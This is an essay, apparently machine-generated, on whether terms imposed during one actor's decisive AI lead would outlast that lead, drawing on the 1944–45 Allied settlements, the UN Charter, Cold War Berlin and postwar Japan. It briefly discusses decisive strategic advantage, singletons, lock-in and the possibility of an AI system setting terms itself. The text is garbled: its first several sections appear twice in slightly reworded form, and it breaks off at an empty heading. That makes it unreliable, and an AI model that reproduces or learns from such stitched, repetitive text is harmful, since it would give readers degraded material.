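# Would a settlement made during one actor's decisive AI lead last only as long as the lead?

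## What does it mean for a settlement to last by deterrence, by consent or by dominance?

In international politics, a settlement is a set of terms on borders, rights, weapons or institutions that parties with conflicting interests accept or have imposed on them. Settlements usually follow wars, and some last much longer than others. Much of what the victors of the Second World War arranged in 1944 and 1945 held for decades. A common explanation is that no single victor could rewrite the terms, because the others were strong enough to make the attempt dangerous and, on some matters, had a formal right to refuse. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence have raised the possibility of a different kind of settlement, whose terms one state, coalition or company would set while its AI systems put it far ahead of everyone else. Nobody holds such a lead now, and perhaps nobody ever will. If somebody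 did, the terms might not outlast it.

### The arrangements of 1944 and 1945

The Allies began dividing Germany before they had beaten it. In London on 12 September 1944, American, British and Soviet diplomats adopted the *Protocol on Zones of Occupation and the Administration of “Greater Berlin”* (1944), reprinted by German History in Documents and Images. It set out three zones and a jointly occupied Berlin. The Soviet Union got the eastern zone, but the text doesn't name the occupiers of the two western zones because the governments had not yet agreed who would take which. Four weeks later the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, met Stalin in Moscow, and in one evening they dealt with much of the Balkans. According to the British minutes, the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow, 9 October 1944* (1944), Churchill asked for the first say in Greece, left Romania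 to Stalin, and advised against the phrase "dividing into spheres" because it might shock the Americans. A sphere of influence is a region where one outside power has the leading say. The minutes contain no figures, but according to the International Churchill Society's *October 9, 1944*, Churchill wrote percentages of influence for five countries on a half-sheet of paper, and Stalin ticked it. The bargaining continued the next day, when, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow on 10 October 1944* (1944), the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, told his British counterpart that the Red Army, after its losses in Hungary, would not understand an even split there.

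The American, British and Soviet leaders met at Yalta in February 1945. CVCE's *Protocol of Proceedings at the Yalta Conference* (1945) records that they gave France an occupation zone taken from the British and American ones and favoured an eastern frontier for Poland close to the Curzon Line. In return for joining the war on Japan, they promised Stalin the Kuril Islands, southern Sakhalin and rights in Chinese ports and railways, leaving the American president to get the Chinese leader's agreement afterwards. They also settled how the Security Council, the body responsible for peace in a planned world organisation, would vote. Fifty nations drafted that organisation's founding treaty, the United Nations Charter, between 25 April and 26 June (United Nations, *The San Francisco Conference*), and it came into force on 24 October. After the Charter was signed but before it took effect, the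 leaders of the three countries met at Potsdam. Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol of the Proceedings of the Berlin Conference* (1945), each commander-in-chief held supreme authority in his own zone, and the four commanders held it jointly for Germany as a whole.

The Charter entered into force little more than thirteen months after the London protocol, partly because the leaders postponed some decisions. At Potsdam they left Poland's western frontier to a future peace settlement and meanwhile put the land up to the Oder and western Neisse rivers under Polish administration. They also agreed "in principle" that the Soviet Union should have Königsberg, though experts still had to examine the frontier there. Churchill had seen the advantage of provisional terms the previous October, when he told Stalin that the Americans would find it easier to settle at an armistice table, where the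 president could decide, than at a peace table, where he would have to consult the Senate.

### Four reasons why terms persist

A revision is a change to the terms of a settlement, by force, threat or agreement. Terms last when nobody tries to revise them or when those who try fail, and the reasons for this differ in ways that matter later.

In mutual deterrence, each side refrains from revising the terms by force because the other could inflict more harm than the change would be worth. The usual example is the western boundary of the Soviet zone in Germany. Two armed blocs faced each other across it for decades and neither tried to move it by force, though how much of this was due to deterrence is a question of evidence. Between nuclear-armed states, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that could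 lose its whole arsenal in one attack cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, so its rival has less reason to hold back.

A settlement may also last by consent, meaning that rivals must agree, in law or in practice, before its terms change. A veto is the strongest form of this requirement. For example, *Chapter XVIII* of the United Nations Charter requires an amendment to win the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly, where every member state sits, and then ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (today China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Abolishing the veto would therefore take the agreement of every state that has one. The members may call a conference to review the whole Charter, and no permanent member can block that call, but the conference's recommendations take effect only if all five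 ratify them.

Churchill gave Stalin an example of what such a rule protects. If parties to a dispute could not vote on it, he said, China might ask for Hong Kong, and Britain and China would have to leave the room while Russia and the United States settled the matter. But a consent rule preserves only what a veto-holder minds losing. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists changes that went through, including one adopted by the General Assembly in 1963 that enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen while the five permanent members kept their vetoes.

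Under dominance, one party can enforce or change the terms, and no other party can stop it or do it enough harm to deter it. In 1945, the victors together held this position over Germany. They decided that it would have no central government for the time being. They also planned a peace settlement for a German government to accept, in the words of the U.S. State Department text, "when a government adequate for the purpose is established", which left the victors to judge when such a government existed. These steps laid the basis for an imposed settlement, in which one side dictates the terms after a conflict instead of negotiating them.

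The arrangements of 1945 were therefore of two kinds. The victors bargained with one another, since each could resist the others. They dictated terms to Germany and came close to doing the same to Poland. Churchill told Stalin that the Polish leaders, once in Moscow, could "be forced to settle". The claim that a balance of power upheld the terms of 1945 can apply only to relations among the victors, because Germans in 1946 lived under dominance whatever the four occupiers thought of each other.

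Finally, a settlement may last because nobody wants to change its terms any more. Alsace changed hands between France and Germany four times from 1871 to 1945. No German government has asked for it since, so the border needs very little guarding.

Most real terms depend on more than one of these supports, and the support can change while the wording stays the same. French and allied troops retook Alsace in a war, but their presence does little to explain why it is French now. It therefore makes more sense to ask what sustains a particular term at a particular time than what sustains "the postwar order" as a whole.

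A distribution of power is unipolar when one actor far outweighs every other, as most scholars think the United States did after the Soviet Union collapsed. Unipolarity does not guarantee dominance, because a much weaker opponent may still be able to hurt the strong actor more than the issue is worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, which amounts to dominance over everybody at once. If someone gains that advantage and keeps it, the result is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.

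### The argument in premises

In these terms, the argument that a settlement made during a decisive AI lead would last only as long as the lead takes four lines.

1. The terms of 1945 lasted partly because rivals of comparable strength deterred one another from revising them.
2. They lasted partly because each rival's consent was needed to change them.
3. An actor with a decisive lead in AI would face neither check.
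4. So the terms it set would persist only through its supremacy.

The conclusion does not quite follow. "Partly" is the right word in both historical premises, since some of the terms may have held because people came to want them or stopped minding them. If that could happen to terms that balanced rivals made, it could presumably happen to terms that a dominant actor made, and those terms would then persist for reasons other than the actor's supremacy. The argument therefore also needs the claim that nothing else would come to hold the terms in place while the leader was still on top. That is an empirical claim about what people and institutions do over decades, and it seems to me the least examined part of the argument.

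## What does it mean for a settlement to last by deterrence, by consent or by dominance?

In international politics, a settlement is a set of terms on borders, rights, weapons or institutions that parties with conflicting interests accept or have imposed on them. Settlements usually follow wars, and some last much longer than others. Much of what the victors of the Second World War arranged in 1944 and 1945 held for decades. A common explanation is that no single victor could rewrite the terms, because the others were strong enough to make trying risky and on some matters had a formal right to refuse. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence have raised the possibility that one state, coalition or company could set the terms of a settlement while its AI systems put it far ahead of everyone else. Nobody has such a lead now, and perhaps nobody ever will. If somebody did, the terms might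 not outlast the lead.

### The arrangements of 1944 and 1945

The Allies began dividing Germany before they had beaten it. On 12 September 1944, American, British and Soviet diplomats meeting in London adopted the *Protocol on Zones of Occupation and the Administration of “Greater Berlin”* (1944), reprinted by German History in Documents and Images. It divided Germany into three zones and a jointly occupied Berlin. The Soviet Union got the eastern zone, but the text has asterisks in place of the occupiers' names for the two western zones because the governments had not yet agreed who would take which. Four weeks later the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, went to Moscow and discussed much of the Balkans with Stalin in one evening. In the British minutes, the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow, 9 October 1944* (1944), Churchill asks for the leading say in Greece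 and leaves Romania to Stalin. He also advises against the phrase "dividing into spheres", meaning regions where one outside power has the leading say, because it might shock the Americans. The minutes contain no figures, but according to the International Churchill Society's *October 9, 1944*, Churchill wrote down percentages of influence for five countries and Stalin ticked the paper. When the bargaining continued the next day, the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, told his British counterpart that the Red Army, after its losses in Hungary, would not understand an even split there, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow on 10 October 1944* (1944).

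Churchill, Stalin and the American president, Franklin Roosevelt, met at Yalta in February 1945. The *Protocol of Proceedings at the Yalta Conference* (1945), published by the Luxembourg archive CVCE, records that they gave France a zone out of the British and American ones and backed an eastern frontier for Poland close to the Curzon Line, a boundary from the diplomacy of 1920. They promised Stalin the Kuril Islands, southern Sakhalin and rights in Chinese ports and railways for joining the war on Japan, and left Roosevelt to get the Chinese leader's agreement to the port and railway rights afterwards. They also fixed how the Security Council, the body responsible for peace in a planned world organisation, would vote. Fifty nations then drafted that organisation's founding treaty, the United Nations Charter, in "exactly two months" (United Nations, *The San Francisco Conference*), from 25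 April to 26 June, and it came into force on 24 October. In July the American, British and Soviet leaders met again, at Potsdam outside Berlin. Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol of the Proceedings of the Berlin Conference* (1945), each commander-in-chief, including the French one, held supreme authority in his own zone, and the four held it jointly for Germany as a whole.

The Charter entered into force little more than thirteen months after the London protocol, partly because the Allies postponed some decisions. At Potsdam the leaders left Poland's western frontier to a future peace settlement and put the land up to the Oder and western Neisse rivers under Polish administration in the meantime. They agreed "in principle" that the Soviet Union should have Königsberg, but experts still had to examine the line. Churchill had seen an advantage in provisional terms the previous October,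 when he told Stalin that the Americans would find it easier to settle at an armistice table, where the president could decide, than at a peace table, where he would have to consult the Senate.

### Four reasons why terms persist

A revision is a change to a settlement's terms by force, threat or agreement. The terms last when nobody tries to revise them or every attempt fails, and this can happen for different reasons.

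In mutual deterrence, each side refrains from revising the terms by force because the other could inflict more harm than the change would be worth. The usual example is the western boundary of the Soviet zone in Germany. Two armed blocs faced each other across it for decades and neither tried to move it by force, though how much of this was due to deterrence is a question of evidence. Between nuclear-armed states, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A state that could lose its whole arsenal in one attack cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, so its rival has less reason to hold back.

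Rivals may also have to consent. Consent here means a requirement, in law or in practice, that a party agree before the terms change, and a veto is its strongest form. The clearest case is the rule for amending the United Nations Charter, in *Chapter XVIII*. Two thirds of member states must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (today China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Abolishing the veto would therefore take the agreement of every state that has one. No permanent member can block a conference to review the whole Charter, but the conference's recommendations take effect only if all five ratify them.

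Churchill told Stalin why a great power might want a veto. According to the Wilson Center minutes, he said that if parties to a dispute could not vote on it, China might ask for Hong Kong, and Britain and China would have to leave the room while Russia and the United States settled the matter. But a settlement that depends on the veto-holders' consent can still change in ways they don't mind. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists changes that went through, including one, adopted by the General Assembly in 1963, that enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen while the five permanent members kept their vetoes.

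Under dominance, one party can enforce or change the terms, and no other party can stop it or harm it enough to deter it. The victors over Germany together held this position in 1945. They decided that Germany would have no central government for the time being. They also planned a peace settlement for Germany to accept, in the words of the U.S. State Department text, "when a government adequate for the purpose is established", which left them to judge when such a government existed. These decisions laid the groundwork for an imposed settlement, in which one side dictates the terms after a conflict instead of negotiating them.

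In 1945 the victors bargained with one another, since each could resist the others, but they dictated terms to Germany and came close to doing so to Poland. Churchill told Stalin that the Polish leaders, once in Moscow, could "be forced to settle". The claim that a balance of power upheld the terms of 1945 can therefore apply only to relations among the victors, because Germans in 1946 lived under dominance whatever the four occupiers thought of each other.

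Finally, a settlement may last because nobody wants to change its terms any longer. Alsace changed hands between France and Germany four times from 1871 to 1945. No German government has asked for it since, so the border needs very little guarding.

Most real settlement terms depend on more than one of deterrence, consent and dominance, and what keeps a term in place can change while its wording stays the same. French and allied troops retook Alsace in a war, but their presence is a poor explanation of why it is French now. It therefore makes more sense to ask what keeps a particular term in place at a particular time than to ask what keeps "the postwar order" in place.

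A distribution of power is unipolar when one actor far outweighs every other, as many scholars think the United States did after the Soviet Union collapsed. Such an actor may still lack dominance, because a much weaker opponent may be able to hurt it more than the issue is worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a stronger term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, which amounts to dominance over everybody at once. A world in which someone holds that position and keeps it is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside.

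### The argument in premises

Four lines are enough to state the argument that a settlement made during a decisive AI lead would last only as long as the lead.

1. The terms of 1945 lasted partly because rivals of comparable strength deterred one another from revising them.
2. They lasted partly because no rival could change them without the others' consent.
3. An actor with a decisive lead in AI would face neither check.
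4. So the terms it set would persist only through its supremacy.

The conclusion does not quite follow. "Partly" is the right word in both historical premises, since some of the terms may have held because people came to want them or stopped minding them. If that could happen to terms made by balanced rivals, it could presumably happen to terms made by a dominant actor, which could then outlast its dominance. The argument also has to assume that nothing else would come to sustain the terms while the leader was still dominant, which is an empirical claim about what people and institutions do over years or decades.

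The stated premises can also fail separately. If exhaustion after the war did more than deterrence or vetoes to keep the lines of 1945 in place, the comparison with 1945 would lose its force, although an unchecked leader's terms might still be fragile for other reasons. Specialists disagree about whether a leader in AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. If it could not, the rival could go on deterring the revisions it would fight over, perhaps only those touching its own territory and government, while the leader had its way on everything else. Even a leader that feared nobody's weapons might in practice need the agreement of others, such as the countries that supply its chips or the officials who would have to carry out its terms abroad.

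### The withdrawal question

We can sort these cases partly by asking what would happen to a term if its strongest backer lost its power, which I'll call the withdrawal question. It is hard to see what would have kept the Potsdam terms in force if the occupying armies had left Germany in the autumn of 1945. If American power had vanished in 1965, four other governments would still have had to ratify any amendment to the UN Charter. If the French army disbanded tomorrow, Alsace would very probably stay French.

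Terms that rest on mutual deterrence alone also fail the test, because if one side loses its power, the other is free to revise them. This counts against a simple reading of the argument, on which balanced settlements are durable and dominated ones fragile. A balance needs two powers to stay strong, while a dominated settlement needs only one. But a balance does restrain the strong parties themselves, whereas a dominant party can abandon its own terms at the height of its power. The withdrawal question doesn't cover this difference, because it concerns decline.

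In what political scientists call a commitment problem, a bargain fails, or is not believed, because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. At Yalta, the three Allied leaders pledged "free and unfettered elections" in Poland. But the Red Army held the country, and Britain and the United States had no means they were willing to use to make Stalin keep the pledge. Terms that rest on dominance can therefore end either because the dominant side loses its power or because it changes its mind.

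### Lock-in of the terms and lock-in of the ruler

Lock-in means that terms have become so hard to change that they persist for a very long time, whatever people later want. The LessWrong essay *What is lock-in?* compares several rival definitions. Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023) call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition doesn't require a ruler, so a border or a voting rule could meet it. Because the definition depends on probability, a term that survived eighty years by luck was never locked in. In the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, which starts from Bostrom's singleton, terms last because the ruler lasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, and if an AGI singleton has values that do not change over time, those values are locked in.

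A ruler's supremacy and the terms it imposes can last for different lengths of time. An immovable ruler might rewrite the terms every year, which is why Riedel has to add the condition about stable values. Terms can also outlive the ruler's power, as when Belgium kept the civil code introduced under Napoleon long after his defeat. In the four-line argument, how long the terms last depends on how long the supremacy lasts, but the argument leaves open how long that would be. Someone who accepts the whole argument may therefore feel relieved if they expect an AI lead to vanish within a few years, or fear a settlement with no end if they expect the leader to become a singleton.

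Much depends on who the leader is. The members of a coalition may be able to check one another even while they dominate everyone else, as the occupiers of Germany did, and some of the terms would then rest on consent within the coalition. A leading company would operate on some state's territory, within reach of its courts and police, so that state may turn out to be the strongest backer of the company's terms. If an AI system set the terms itself, without people directing it, there might be no obvious counterpart to the deaths, successions and elections that have ended many periods of dominance.

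## What kept the terms of 1945 in place?

Some of the terms of 1945 failed within three years. The victors had agreed at Potsdam to govern Germany jointly and treat it as one economic unit, but the Soviet commander walked out of their joint council in March 1948, and by the end of 1949 there were two German states. Poland held its promised election in January 1947, but the communists rigged it. According to Brookings' *The lessons of San Francisco* (2015), the order of 1945 failed "completely, almost immediately", because its planners had relied on the major powers acting together at the United Nations. That is a fair judgement on the plans for cooperation, but not on the borders, occupation rights and voting rules, many of which outlived the people who wrote them, for quite different reasons.

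### The line through Germany

The Allies drew the boundary of the Soviet zone as a convenience for the occupation. It became a frontier between two armed blocs partly because neither side cared enough about the other's half to fight for it. President Truman said in July 1945 that, thanks to Hitler, there would be a Slav Europe for a long time to come, and added, "I don't think it is so bad" (Marc Trachtenberg, *The Rules-Based International Order*, 2025).

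Berlin was harder to leave alone, because the Western governments had a right to be there but no means of defending their sectors, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Stalin closed the roads, railways and canals to them in June 1948. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for eleven months, Soviet forces did not shoot the aircraft down, and Stalin reopened the routes in May 1949. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded in November 1958 that the Western troops leave within six months, and then let the deadline pass. During the crisis that followed, Trachtenberg writes, the United States, Britain and France set up an organisation called LIVE OAK to plan for the Soviets or East Germans cutting off access to the city, and the Americans were prepared to act alone if the other two would not. In August 1961 the East German government built a wall around West Berlin, which stopped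 East Germans from leaving, but the Western garrisons stayed.

By then mutual deterrence is a good explanation, but it is a weaker one for the blockade, because the Soviet Union did not test an atomic bomb until August 1949. Stalin may have held back from fear of American bombs, or because his country had lost more than twenty million people and could not face another war. On the Western side, the size of the Soviet army in Germany was reason enough not to send tanks up the road to Berlin. If deterrence kept the terms in place from the start, it did so between two sides with very unequal weapons.

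Korea gives some idea of what might have happened if the Americans had gone home. In August 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided the country at the 38th parallel, another temporary occupation line. Soviet troops left at the end of 1948 and American troops in the middle of 1949. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, less than a year after the Americans left. A large American army returned, and after three years of war the two sides stopped not far from where they had begun. One case can't settle the matter, and East Germany in 1950 had neither an army like North Korea's nor leaders so keen on a war.

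### Eastern Europe and the Western alliance

On the Soviet side of the line, the terms rested on Soviet dominance. Churchill's half-sheet of paper had given Britain and the Soviet Union equal influence in Hungary and Yugoslavia. Britain got no influence in Hungary, because the Red Army was there and the British army was nowhere near. Yugoslavia, which had a communist government with its own army and no Soviet garrison, broke with Stalin in 1948 and survived.

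After an uprising in Budapest in 1956, Imre Nagy's government announced on 1 November that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Three days later the Soviet army attacked the capital. Some 2,500 Hungarians died and about 200,000 fled abroad. The Czechoslovak communists were more careful in 1968. They relaxed censorship and planned economic reforms while promising to stay in the alliance, but the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded that August anyway. Both times the Soviet delegate vetoed a Security Council resolution, and Western governments protested but sent no troops. Without Soviet intervention, the communist government in Budapest would very probably have fallen in 1956, and the one in Prague would have become very different from those in neighbouring countries.

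In Hungary, the two kinds of support worked together. The balance between the blocs deterred the United States from interfering, which protected Soviet dominance there. Anyone who credits the balance of power with preserving the settlement has to count that protection among its effects.

American power in Western Europe was less complete. G. John Ikenberry, the best-known academic defender of the American-led order, says it lasted because the United States accepted limits on its power, through NATO and other institutions, and weaker countries accepted its leadership in return. Trachtenberg doubts that the Europeans ever struck such a bargain. He agrees that NATO strengthened the American commitment to Europe but finds little sign that it restrained the Americans, who had set up a separate command in Europe so that they could act without their allies.

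On his account, the Americans were restrained by their need for the Europeans. In late 1950 the United States threatened to keep its combat troops out of Europe unless the allies accepted rapid West German rearmament, but it had to back down. In 1954 the French refused to ratify a joint European army that President Eisenhower badly wanted, and a plan for a shared nuclear fleet collapsed in the 1960s. The Americans could not build a counterweight to the Soviet Union out of unwilling allies, so even a militarily weak ally had some influence. A leader in AI might have no rival to balance, and therefore less need of allies.

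Even so, the Americans got their way on the matter they cared about most. According to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024), the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, renounced developing nuclear weapons in West Germany in 1954 as a condition of joining NATO and rearming. The West Germans still hoped for a share in Western nuclear forces, and the plan for a joint fleet would have given them a limited say. Trachtenberg writes that they were made to accept a non-nuclear status in 1963. This is his main example of Europeans deferring to the United States for fear of what it might do if they refused.

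### Rights and rules that needed agreement

When the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France allowed the two German states to govern themselves, they kept rights over Berlin and over "Germany as a whole" that neither state could cancel. A united Germany therefore needed a treaty with the four powers. They and the two German states signed the Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany in Moscow on 12 September 1990. United Germany accepted its existing borders as final, renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and limited its armed forces to 370,000. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its troops by the end of 1994, and the four powers gave up all their remaining rights.

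Here the change came through consent, roughly as the law required, though power still affected the conditions of that consent. The Soviet government objected for months to a united Germany in NATO but eventually agreed, in a deal that included West German money for its departing troops. Costigliola's *An 'Arm Around the Shoulder'* quotes Robert Zoellick, who oversaw the American side of the negotiations, telling the Senate that same September that united Germany "will stand with us as an ally". The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, disliked the speed of unification, and the French president also had doubts. Each could have refused to sign, but neither was willing to oppose the Germans and the Americans alone. The Soviet Union signed fifteen months before it ceased to exist, so the question of who would inherit its right to be consulted never arose.

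Of the terms set in 1945, the United Nations Charter does best on the withdrawal question. Article 108 requires the permanent members to ratify any amendment, and they have sometimes ratified changes that they had opposed. In 1963 France and the Soviet Union voted against enlarging the Security Council, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified the change by 31 August 1965, when it came into force, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*. The larger Council needed nine votes for a decision instead of seven, so the General Assembly had to correct the matching number in Article 109, which covers conferences to review the Charter (United Nations, 1966). United Nations treaty records show that the correction came into force on 12 June 1968, two and a half years after the Assembly voted for it. Another paragraph of Article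 109 put a review conference on the agenda of the Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, but no such conference has ever met.

Since 1945, one permanent member has lost most of its territory and another has dissolved. The Republic of China lost the Chinese mainland to the communists in 1949 but, with American support, kept the Chinese seat and its veto for another twenty-two years. In 1971 the General Assembly gave the seat to the People's Republic by treating the matter as a question of who represented China. This required no Charter amendment, so the Republic of China could not veto the change. Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991 with almost no objection. Article 23 of the Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" among the permanent members.

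The Charter may have lasted partly because it constrains the most powerful states so little. A state that can veto any action against itself has little reason to leave. Trachtenberg thinks that from 1946 the UN could no longer play a fundamental part in world politics, because it worked only when the major powers agreed. The amendment rule also preserves provisions that nobody uses any more. Article 107 still exempts from the Charter's restrictions any action that the victors took or authorised against their wartime enemies as a result of the war. The General Assembly called such clauses obsolete in 1995, but they remain in the text.

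A consent rule also can't make a strong member stay in an arrangement it has come to dislike. At Bretton Woods in July 1944, the Allied governments agreed on a monetary system of more or less fixed exchange rates, in which foreign governments could exchange their dollars for gold. By the 1960s, foreign governments held more dollars than the United States could have redeemed. Trachtenberg shows that American officials asked surplus countries for favours and restricted investment abroad to protect the dollar, and came to see the system as a straitjacket. They gave it up in the early 1970s, when the United States still had the strongest economy in the world. By the measure Trachtenberg uses, world imports and exports then rose from about 24 per cent of output in 1969 to 61 per cent in 2008, although Robert Roosa, a former Treasury official, had warned that floating rates would invite economic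 warfare.

### The settlement with Japan

In Asia the United States acted without Soviet consent. In August 1945 Stalin asked for a share in the occupation of Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, and Truman refused. American officials then ran the occupation largely by themselves and wrote most of the constitution that took effect in 1947, including the article in which Japan renounces war. In September 1951, forty-eight countries signed a peace treaty with Japan in San Francisco. The Soviet delegation attended the conference but refused to sign, and neither Chinese government was invited. Japan signed a security treaty with the United States on the same day.

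The treaty is now seventy-five years old, and the Japanese have never amended the constitution. This suggests that terms can last without a rival's consent. The Soviet Union could not reach Japan against the American navy, so its refusal to sign had little effect, though it did leave some matters unsettled. Under the treaty Japan gave up the Kuril Islands, which Soviet troops had occupied in 1945, but the text does not name a new owner. Japan still claims the southernmost islands, and it has never signed a peace treaty with the Soviet Union or Russia.

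Japan offers little evidence on whether the settlement would survive an American withdrawal, because American bases stayed after the occupation ended in 1952. The constitution needed no American enforcement after that, since many Japanese voters wanted to keep it and amending it takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament and then a referendum. But nobody has seen it survive without the alliance, and statistical studies are better evidence than one country on whether imposed regimes generally last.

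### Rival explanations

Most of the scholarly debate is about why the two blocs never fought each other. That does not fully explain why the terms lasted, since great powers can agree to rewrite a settlement without fighting, as they did in 1990. But an explanation of the peace will usually also explain why the terms that either bloc would have had to fight to change lasted.

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, credited bipolarity, a distribution of power in which two states are far stronger than all others. He reasoned that each of the two knows where the danger lies and cannot wait for a third power to deal with it, as states did in the 1930s. Neither depends on its allies so heavily that losing one would be a disaster or that one could drag it into a war. Each matches the other mainly by its own efforts, which are easier to judge than the loyalty of a coalition. The argument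 fits the line through Germany well. It became very influential after Waltz developed it into a full theory in 1979, though the Cold War was essentially its only case. Richard Ned Lebow objected in 1994 that theories of this family had explained the Soviet Union's surrender of its empire only after the event. They also don't explain why a border such as the one between Germany and Poland outlived bipolarity.

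The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who gave the peace its name, called the Cold War the longest period of stability among great powers in the century in a 1986 article quoted by International Policy Digest. He accepted much of what Waltz said about bipolarity and added other causes. The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and traded little, so they had few everyday quarrels. Nuclear weapons made their leaders cautious, and satellites let each side count the other's missiles, which reduced the fear of a surprise attack. Over time the leaders developed unwritten rules. They respected each other's spheres of influence, avoided direct fighting between their own troops, and put up with awkward arrangements such as divided Berlin because any change was risky.

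Gaddis wrote that the system came about "[w]ithout anyone's having designed it", in a passage quoted in an excerpt from Graham Allison on History News Network. In his full essay, *The Myth of the Liberal Order* (Foreign Affairs, 2018), Allison argues that the long peace was a by-product first of a dangerous balance between the two superpowers and then of a short period of American dominance. A critic replied in Foreign Affairs that serious defenders of the postwar institutions had always treated them as a complement to American power. If Allison is right about the second period, American dominance kept the terms in place after 1991, at least for a while, which would count against the view that only rivals can do so.

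The peace after 1945 may also need less explanation than the discussion so far implies. *The Long Peace*, a study that applies a probability model to the war record of the major powers, finds that stretches of peace as long as the forty-two years then in question occurred slightly more than 30 per cent of the time over eighteen decades. Major powers were less involved in war from 1816 to 1913 than during the Cold War. If long stretches of peace are fairly common, the absence of a third world war is weak evidence for any particular cause of it. Berlin is better evidence, because the historical record shows leaders considering force there and deciding against it.

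Nuclear weapons are the most commonly cited cause, and Waltz gave them more credit in his later work. They explain the caution of 1961 better than the caution of 1948, when only the Americans had them. A minority of scholars think the weapons made little difference, because the victors had what they wanted in 1945, remembered the last war, and would have kept the peace with conventional armies. The two accounts make the same prediction for almost every year of the Cold War, which is why the dispute has gone on so long.

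Trachtenberg dates a relatively stable peace to 1963, not 1945. If the Americans accepted Soviet control of the east and the Soviets accepted the Western position in the west, it is not obvious what the two sides had to fight about. In an earlier book, *A Constructed Peace* (1999), he argues that they were at odds over German power, and above all over whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The West needed German strength to defend itself, and the Soviet leaders feared that strength. On this account, Khrushchev pressed on Berlin, where the West was weakest, largely because he was worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. Under the working arrangements reached in 1963, Germany would stay divided, Western troops would stay in West Berlin, and West Germany would have no nuclear weapons. Kirkus Reviews noted that much of the work went on inside NATO, perhaps more than between Washington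 and Moscow.

If Trachtenberg is right, the comparison with 1945 needs adjusting, because much of what lasted came out of eighteen years of crises rather than the settlement of that year. Peace also took more than a balance between the superpowers, since the United States had to make its own ally accept a restriction the ally did not want. Trachtenberg stresses in his 2025 article that the understanding with the Soviet Union rested on respect for a rival's power and interests. A leader with no rival would not have that reason to seek an understanding, though it would also have nobody whose fears it needed to calm.

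Other writers credit changes in the defeated countries. West Germany and Japan became rich democracies and allies of the states that had beaten them, and their voters slowly lost interest in revising the terms. Through the 1950s every large West German party refused to accept the Oder–Neisse line as the border with Poland, and the government recognised it only in 1970, with a reservation about a final peace treaty. By then a generation of Poles had grown up in the towns that the Germans had left. American protection and twenty years of prosperity probably made the loss easier to accept. If so, outside power gave acceptance time to grow, and acceptance later replaced much of that power in keeping the terms in place.

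### What fell with Soviet power

The collapse of 1989–1991 was close to a test of whether the terms of 1945 would survive Soviet withdrawal. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany when the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, but he chose not to use them. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell within months of one another, Germany united in October 1990, the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. The frontiers that Stalin had drawn mostly stayed in place. Germany and Poland confirmed their border by treaty in November 1990, as the final settlement required. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had hesitated in the spring, with expellee voters in mind, but he wanted unification and could not have had it without guaranteeing the border. Poland made no claim to the lands it had lost in the east, although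 they now belonged to much weaker neighbours. Russia kept Königsberg, which it calls Kaliningrad, even though Lithuanian independence cut it off from the rest of the country.

| Arrangement | Main support | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing line in Germany | Mutual deterrence, with Soviet force holding the eastern side | Ended in 1990, after Soviet leaders stopped enforcing it |
| Western presence in Berlin | Mutual deterrence | Troops stayed until 1994 and left after unification |
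| Four-power rights over Germany | Consent of the four holders | The four gave them up in the 1990 treaty |
| Soviet control of Eastern Europe | Soviet dominance | Collapsed in 1989–1991 |
| German–Polish border | Soviet dominance at first, later German acceptance | Still in place |
| West Germany's non-nuclear status | American pressure, later German consent | Still in place for united Germany |
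| United Nations Charter | Consent, through the veto on amendments | Still in force, with a larger Security Council |
| Bretton Woods exchange rates | American willingness to exchange dollars for gold | The United States abandoned them in the early 1970s |
| Settlement with Japan | American dominance, later Japanese acceptance | Still in force, without a Russian–Japanese peace treaty |

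## What happened to terms set while one state was far ahead of the rest?

The 1945 settlement is weak evidence about a leader who could ignore every other state, because the victors had to take one another into account. The United States has been far ahead of every other state twice since then. No other country had an atomic bomb until August 1949, and no other country came near the United States in overall power for fifteen years or more after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. During the atomic monopoly, American governments got very little from the Soviet Union that Stalin did not want to give. In the 1990s they got a great deal, but much of it has not lasted.

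### The atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

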